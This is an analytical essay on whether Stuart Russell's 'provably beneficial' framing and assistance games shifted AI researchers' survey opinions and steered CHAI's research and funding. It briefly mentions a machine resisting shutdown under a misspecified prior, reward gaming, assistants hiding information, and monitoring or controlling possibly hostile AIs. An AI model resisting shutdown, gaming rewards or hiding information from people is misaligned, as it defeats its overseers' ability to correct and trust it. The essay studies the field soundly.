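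A bigger worry is that people who care about AI safety may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* that they probably are, but argues that there are too few of them to change the main results. The invitations didn't mention risk. In 2023, about 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

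This is good evidence that enthusiasts don't account for the extinction estimates, but they could have inflated the share of respondents who gave the strongest answer about Russell's problem. About 10 per cent of respondents said the social effects of such machines had particularly interested them. In the 2023 survey, 13 per cent placed Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and 54 per cent called it at least very important. In the most extreme case, all of the enthusiasts chose the top answer. Without them, only 3 per cent would have placed the problem among the most important, but 49 per cent would still have called it at least very important.

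### Why opinion changed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which expanded from two conferences to six publication venues. Researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest wherever the team checked. The next table compares the answers about Russell's problem with others from the same surveys. "Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

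| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Russell's problem is harder or much harder than others | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Average probability that human-level AI turns out extremely badly | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
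| Responses to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

Expecting powerful AI sooner doesn't explain why researchers became more concerned about Russell's problem, because the dates don't fit. Their concern rose between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date moved by only one year, and stayed roughly level in 2023, when the forecast moved 13 years closer. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so they can't have caused the earlier rise, and they didn't produce another one. The strongest concern may even have weakened, since the share of researchers who placed the problem among the most important fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

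A general growth of interest in safety explains more. The question about prioritising safety research doesn't mention Russell, and it defines such research broadly enough to include policy work and making algorithms easier to interpret. Support for prioritising it rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, almost exactly as much as the share who thought Russell's problem very important. If his framing had boosted concern about that problem in particular, one might expect that concern to have grown more than support for safety research in general. Russell may still have helped to cause the general rise, since he was one of the best-known researchers arguing for such work.

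The field had also gained new people. In 2023, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started after the TED talk. New people can shift the overall opinion of a field even if nobody changes their mind. In 2022, AI Impacts also invited everyone who had completed the 2016 survey to take part again. Comparing the same people's answers in both years would help to separate persuasion from turnover.

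Researchers can also agree with Russell's passage without believing in catastrophe. In 2022, only 18 per cent said the problem was unreal or unimportant, but 25 per cent gave no chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so at least some researchers must take the problem seriously while ruling out such an outcome. This is reasonable, since a machine that maximises a badly chosen score can do harm on a small scale, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt to clean it up again. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in all three surveys.

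Concern about the worst outcomes has grown more recently. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 5 to 10 per cent. The survey had a response rate of 10 per cent and 1,580 usable responses. The article adds that it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

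### What sceptics object to

A researcher unconvinced by Russell might think that alignment is easy, that Russell's solution fails, or that the danger isn't real. Only the first view would suggest that Russell had made alignment look too easy.

In 2016, AI Impacts asked some researchers what people who worry about AI most often misunderstand, and 74 answered. The most common reply, from 13 researchers, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and ten said that people overestimate what current systems can do. AI Impacts had no category for replies that the problem was easy or already solved, although it put 12 replies under "other".

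Russell's passage addresses some of these complaints. Six researchers said people wrongly expect AI to be humanlike or sentient, and five said people wrongly imagine it going outside its programming. His argument depends on neither assumption, because the machine on the farm isn't conscious and follows its program exactly. But neither the passage nor the assistance game addresses the most common complaint, that general AI is a long way off. A researcher who thinks the danger is decades away has little reason to care whether the proposed remedy works.

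The complaint about misunderstanding was still common in 2023. Of 671 researchers, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due almost entirely, or to a large extent, to misunderstandings of AI research. In the same survey, 54 per cent called Russell's problem at least very important. Different random groups answered the two questions, but if both represent the field, at least about 9 per cent of researchers must hold both views. A sober statement of the problem should appeal most to them.

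Similar objections appear in a more recent survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought unethical corporations were the pressing danger, and a third worried more about slow harms to society, such as fake news and inequality, than about rogue AI. A few comments can't show how common these views are, but none of the three depends on believing that someone has found a solution.

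### Testimony from people who use the framework

The surveys don't cover how the framework works in conversation, but some alignment researchers have described it. Ivan Vendrov, who disputed the objection about fully updated deference, reports that having something precise to point to helped him talk to AI researchers. Paul Christiano suggested that the framework might be a reasonable way to explain the problem without talk of killer robots. His suggestion carries some weight because he doubts that the framework solves much.

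Hadfield-Menell's and Cohen's complaints showed that this kind of work is also easy to misunderstand. Vendrov could correct a wrong impression in a conversation, but someone watching a talk online has nobody to ask.

Vendrov's experience is direct evidence for the hopeful hypothesis, but it comes from one person and doesn't show which part of the framework helped. The useful part may have been the precise statement of what goes wrong when a machine has the wrong objective. Russell had already stated this in 2014, without proposing a fix, in the passage AI Impacts used. If that was what made the conversations easier, Russell could have had that benefit without calling a machine "provably beneficial".

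### The experiment nobody has reported

The surveys show that wording can greatly change researchers' answers. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. But when AI Impacts added work on biased models to its examples of safety research, support for such research stayed the same.

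We therefore can't predict from these results how researchers would react to Russell's remedy, but the same method could measure it. One group would read the 2014 passage alone. A second would also read that a machine uncertain about its objective can be proved beneficial, and a third would read both along with the proof's main assumptions. If the remedy makes researchers take the danger more seriously, the second group should rate the problem as more important than the first group does. If it makes the problem look solved, the second group should rate it as easier and less valuable to work on. The third group's ratings would show whether stating the assumptions corrects that impression or only makes the subject look naive. Some copies could leave out Russell's name to test how much of the effect is due to his reputation.

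About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 1,600 in each to detect a difference of 5 points. The 2023 survey had enough respondents for a test that could detect a 10-point difference.

Such an experiment would measure what people think right after reading a few paragraphs. Russell's influence on the field grew over years, through lectures, students, colleagues and a textbook, while AI itself was changing quickly. No survey can show what machine learning researchers would believe today if he had spent those years describing the danger without offering a remedy.

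## Did the framing change what safety researchers worked on?

Russell didn't need to persuade safety researchers that advanced AI could be dangerous, but his framing may have misdirected their effort. If provably beneficial machines looked within reach, researchers and funders might have concentrated on assistance games and neglected harder problems, such as how to make a trained neural network pursue any chosen goal. This could have happened on a large scale only if many of the people who worked on assistance games would otherwise have chosen something harder.

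### Inside CHAI

Any such effect should have been strongest at CHAI, where people heard the case for assistance games from Russell himself. By 2022, Lawrence Chan, the former intern, was a doctoral student there with Russell as one of his advisers. He estimated that less than half of the people at CHAI focused on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Of those, maybe 75 per cent worked on something related to value learning (getting machines to learn what people want), and maybe 25 per cent worked on assistance games in particular. CHAI had about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. If his proportions applied to them, fewer than 15 worked on catastrophic risk, and fewer than four of those worked on assistance games.

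Chan was not working on assistance games, partly because he shared Yudkowsky's objections. He doubted that anyone would find a good way to keep explicit probabilities over complicated reward functions before very capable AI arrived, and he wanted methods that still work when designers get the AI "a fair bit wrong". He thought this view was not unusual at CHAI. He reported that another student there had run an informal survey in which two thirds of respondents sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell in their published exchange.

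This is weak evidence, because the proportions are one student's impressions and nobody has published the survey, its wording or the number of people who answered. If 12 people answered, eight sided with Yudkowsky, and two changes of mind would have produced a tie. But Chan's estimates would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Even if half of the people focused on catastrophic risk had worked on assistance games, they would still have been less than a quarter of the center.

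CHAI's own account makes the share look larger. Russell's 2020 progress report lists 20 papers among the center's outputs, leaving out its branches at Michigan and Cornell. Sixteen are about learning human preferences or acting on them, and Russell presents 12 of those as work on assistance games. His count is generous, since it includes a paper on inferring people's beliefs about how a device works from how they operate it. He also had a reason to connect papers to the center's mission, because he was reporting on its accomplishments. Still, 16 out of 20 is close to Chan's 75 per cent, so value learning probably dominated the center's safety research.

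Whether that was a diversion depends on which hard problem one has in mind. Ngo complained that Russell had no rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and much of CHAI's work on value learning tried to find one. Seven of the 20 papers are about realistic models of human choice or what happens when the model is wrong. These papers address the gap Ngo pointed out, but not the problem of how to give a trained network a goal. A critic who considers that the main problem could still say that CHAI put most of its effort elsewhere.

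The remaining four papers have little to do with one machine learning one person's preferences. One shows that a trained system that seems robust in other tests can fail badly against an opponent designed to exploit it. Another proves that two programs with limited computing power can cooperate if each can inspect the other. MIRI researchers had conjectured this result, and Andrew Critch proved it there before taking it through peer review at CHAI. CHAI's plans in 2020 also included a theory of embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. MIRI had long wanted this sort of theory. CHAI therefore gave researchers a place in academia to pursue some of the harder theoretical work.

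It is hard to tell how the mix changed afterwards. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counts 54 papers between July 2020 and December 2021, but his overview of the research repeats the 2020 text, including a reference to the center's "first four years". In the next report, which runs to May 2023, he still gives the objective as reorienting AI research towards provably beneficial systems. The papers were more varied than that objective suggests. For 2022, CHAI lists a study of what IT professionals can learn from a survey of users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A count of papers would therefore be poor evidence of how much safety research the center was doing, or of what kind.

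### A place on the reading list

Ngo's introductory course is a clearer case of assistance games taking up room that could have gone to other material. He said in 2022 that he had included them out of an instinct to defer or cater to the academic mainstream. He thought this was probably a mistake and decided to remove them.

On this account, the course included the idea because of Russell's academic standing. Ngo didn't say he had ever thought it made alignment look nearly solved. The idea took up some of the students' reading time, and nobody has reported how many of them went on to work on assistance games as a result.

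Someone then told Ngo that almost everyone they knew in the alignment community was very pessimistic about Russell's agenda, acknowledged that these people might not be typical, and asked whether Ngo's view was basically a consensus. Ngo agreed that the opinion was pretty widespread. He attributed this partly to Russell's doubts about deep learning, which were much stronger than almost any other alignment researcher's and meant that Russell was working in a different paradigm.

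If pessimism was that common by 2022, few established researchers can have been choosing the agenda because it looked easy. Opinion may have been more favourable in 2017, when the off-switch paper was new. One participant in a later discussion of Ngo's remarks said that around 2015 alignment had seemed to everyone as hard as balancing a pencil on its point, and that the research on assistance games was a huge change from that view. The participant had come to see alignment as more tractable, as critics of the framing feared people would, but didn't mention changing their own work as a result.

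### What the money was for

Most of the money CHAI received from funders concerned with AI risk came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $17.1 million by June 2022, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds had together given about $900,000.

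The founding grant was $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) gives mainly field-building reasons for it. The funder expected a center at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, to give those already interested more time for it, and to establish the subject as part of machine learning. It also wanted to support Russell, whom it considered an effective communicator with a good reputation. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

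None of these reasons depends on alignment being nearly solved. Open Philanthropy listed research topics that include several difficulties critics later raised, such as human inconsistency, trade-offs between people, and values defined by vague terms like "health". It made a modest forecast, giving a 50 per cent chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. The grant came before the TED talk and *Human Compatible*, so Russell's best-known public claims can't have influenced it.

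The objections could have influenced the renewal of the center's grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that publishes many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the renewal in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* as $11,955,246 over five years, awarded in January 2021 to expand research and student training. Four months earlier, Russell's progress report had called the off-switch result a "partial solution" because a machine with a misspecified prior could still resist shutdown. Anyone who consulted that report before renewing the grant would have found one of the main objections in it.

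Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* also lists a smaller grant of $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures later recorded another smaller grant, $500,000 for CHAI interns, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

The three grants made directly to the center total about $17.7 million. As a rough estimate, if all of it supported the people focused on catastrophic risk and Chan's proportions held throughout, a quarter, or $4.4 million over about ten years, would have gone to assistance games, and $13.3 million to value learning as a whole. Both figures are probably too high, since less than half of the center worked on catastrophic risk. So a critic who thinks funders lost a large sum to the framing has to count most of value learning as a loss.

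### The comparison with MIRI's research

Funders could have spent the money on other safety research. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his assessment of one alternative, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This research aims for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, including how it should reason about logical facts it can't compute in the time available. MIRI believed that without significant progress on these problems, advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe.

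Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying but doubted that better ones would apply to real systems. He gave this research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured while others did little alignment work. He lowered that to about 10 per cent because he expected other research to succeed first. He thought the most promising alternative was to train systems to reason as people do, or in ways people approve of.

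He also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's theory had won few advocates among AI researchers, so he thought it much less useful for this purpose. By contrast, he noted that CHAI was publishing on value specification and corrigibility, topics that MIRI had also proposed and that his technical advisers consistently found more promising.

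Russell's framing might have attracted money because it put alignment in terms that mainstream researchers already used. Dewey treated those researchers' interest in a topic as a sign that it was promising and as a benefit in itself. An equally important problem that nobody had stated in familiar terms would have done worse by both measures.

Dewey's optimism about learning from humans came mainly from Christiano, who had argued that a machine that starts anywhere near the right interpretation of what people want will ask them questions and avoid manipulating them, and that this will eventually lead it to the right behaviour. This is a more direct argument for tractability than the off-switch theorem, but it wasn't Russell's. Dewey did hope for systems that check with people when unsure, which resembles Russell's proposal, but he suggested getting there through training and the study of calibration,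 and didn't mention assistance games.

He did not recommend abandoning the theory either. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the theory could be useful, and was undecided about funding MIRI's growth. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that it would be particularly difficult to work out late in development how to direct a system's reasoning at the right problems. If Soares is right, Open Philanthropy underinvested in a hard problem. But it had already spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for that research, so it is unlikely that anyone there had simply mistaken Russell's proposal for a solution.

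### How large the field is now

Assistance games are a small part of AI safety today. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of technical work into areas and estimates how many people work full-time on many of them. The figures are rough because the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

| Area | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
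|---|---|---|
| Assistance games and assistive agents | 5 | no estimate |
| AIs that settle for good enough instead of maximising | 4 | 10–50 |
| Safer reinforcement learning | 11 | 20–70 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
| Getting useful work from AIs that may be hostile | 22 | 5–50 |
| Working out the algorithms inside neural networks | 33 | 100–200 |

The entry on the review's website, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, names 17 different authors for the five papers, which gives some idea of the missing estimate, though at least some of them mainly do other research. Two of the papers are about helping people without inferring their preferences, so they leave out the central idea of Russell's approach. Only *AssistanceZero* and the paper on assistants that hide information are directly about assistance games.

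Arb Research's review links to only one source for criticism of assistance games, a summary of historical problem statements, but its entry on working out the algorithms inside networks has eight critiques. Given what Ngo said about opinion in the field, this more likely means that few people still think assistance games are worth arguing about than that people consider them sound. The review also lists ten outputs in agent foundations, a broader area that includes the kind of theory Dewey assessed. So if assistance games once drew people away from that theory, they no longer produce more work than agent foundations does.

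### Recruits, and where they went

There is better evidence that Russell and his center, CHAI, brought people into the field. Jaime Fisac, now a professor at Princeton, became interested after attending a course Russell taught in 2016. By Russell's count, 12 of the 21 papers Fisac had published since that July were directly related to CHAI's goals. Rohin Shah studied programming language theory before he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. Berkeley's AI admissions committee noticed that more applicants were mentioning CHAI, and a record six new doctoral students joined the center in autumn 2020.

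CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. Just over half of the 2020 participants reported that the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. However, the organisers had chosen participants largely on the recommendation of earlier ones. Russell also doesn't say what the changes were, so they may have included moves away from assistance games as well as towards them.

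Many of the people CHAI trained went on to different problems. Shah joined Google DeepMind, where he says he mostly works on making AI systems do what they should, which he considers more pressing than working out what they should do. Arb Research lists him as an author of a paper on a training method that discourages systems from gaming their rewards. Scott Emmons, who led the study of assistants that hide information, also led two papers on whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its reasoning. The review also lists Anca Dragan, a co-author of the original assistance game paper, among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind.

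Shah also credits CHAI with much of the early work behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thinks this reflects well on Russell, who urged researchers to stop writing fixed reward functions by hand before most of them did. The center's 2020 report gives the claim some support. It includes a framework by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan that treats many kinds of human feedback as evidence of the same reward function, and work by Dorsa Sadigh, another Berkeley graduate, on combining demonstrations with comparisons. But OpenAI and DeepMind produced the best-known early demonstration of RLHF with deep networks, in 2017.

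Shah himself doubts that research on assistance games contributed much to the success of today's AI assistants. He credits the theory with a good prediction, since the assistants behave much as it recommended. But he thinks the research looks less useful in hindsight because developers would probably have built such assistants anyway. He objected when another writer cited him as evidence that the research was mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and said he was only mildly against working on it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, was moderately confident that it was mostly irrelevant.

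From the record, I think the framing drew people into safety research and diverted very few from other work. None of these researchers describes giving up a harder problem because Russell's looked nearly solved, and several of those closest to him rejected his agenda or moved on from it. People may not notice or admit such a mistake, so this doesn't rule it out, but the possible loss is limited. If four people at CHAI had worked on assistance games for six years, that would be 24 person-years of research, less than a quarter of what the review estimates people now spend each year on working out the algorithms inside neural networks. The field was much smaller then, though, so each researcher mattered more.

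Russell's recruitment of students into AI safety is harder to credit to the framing. He offered them a course, a respected adviser, funding and colleagues who took AI risk seriously, which would have attracted people even if he had never described machines as provably beneficial. Most of the evidence also comes from his own reports, which list the students who did well but can't show how many would have entered AI safety without him.
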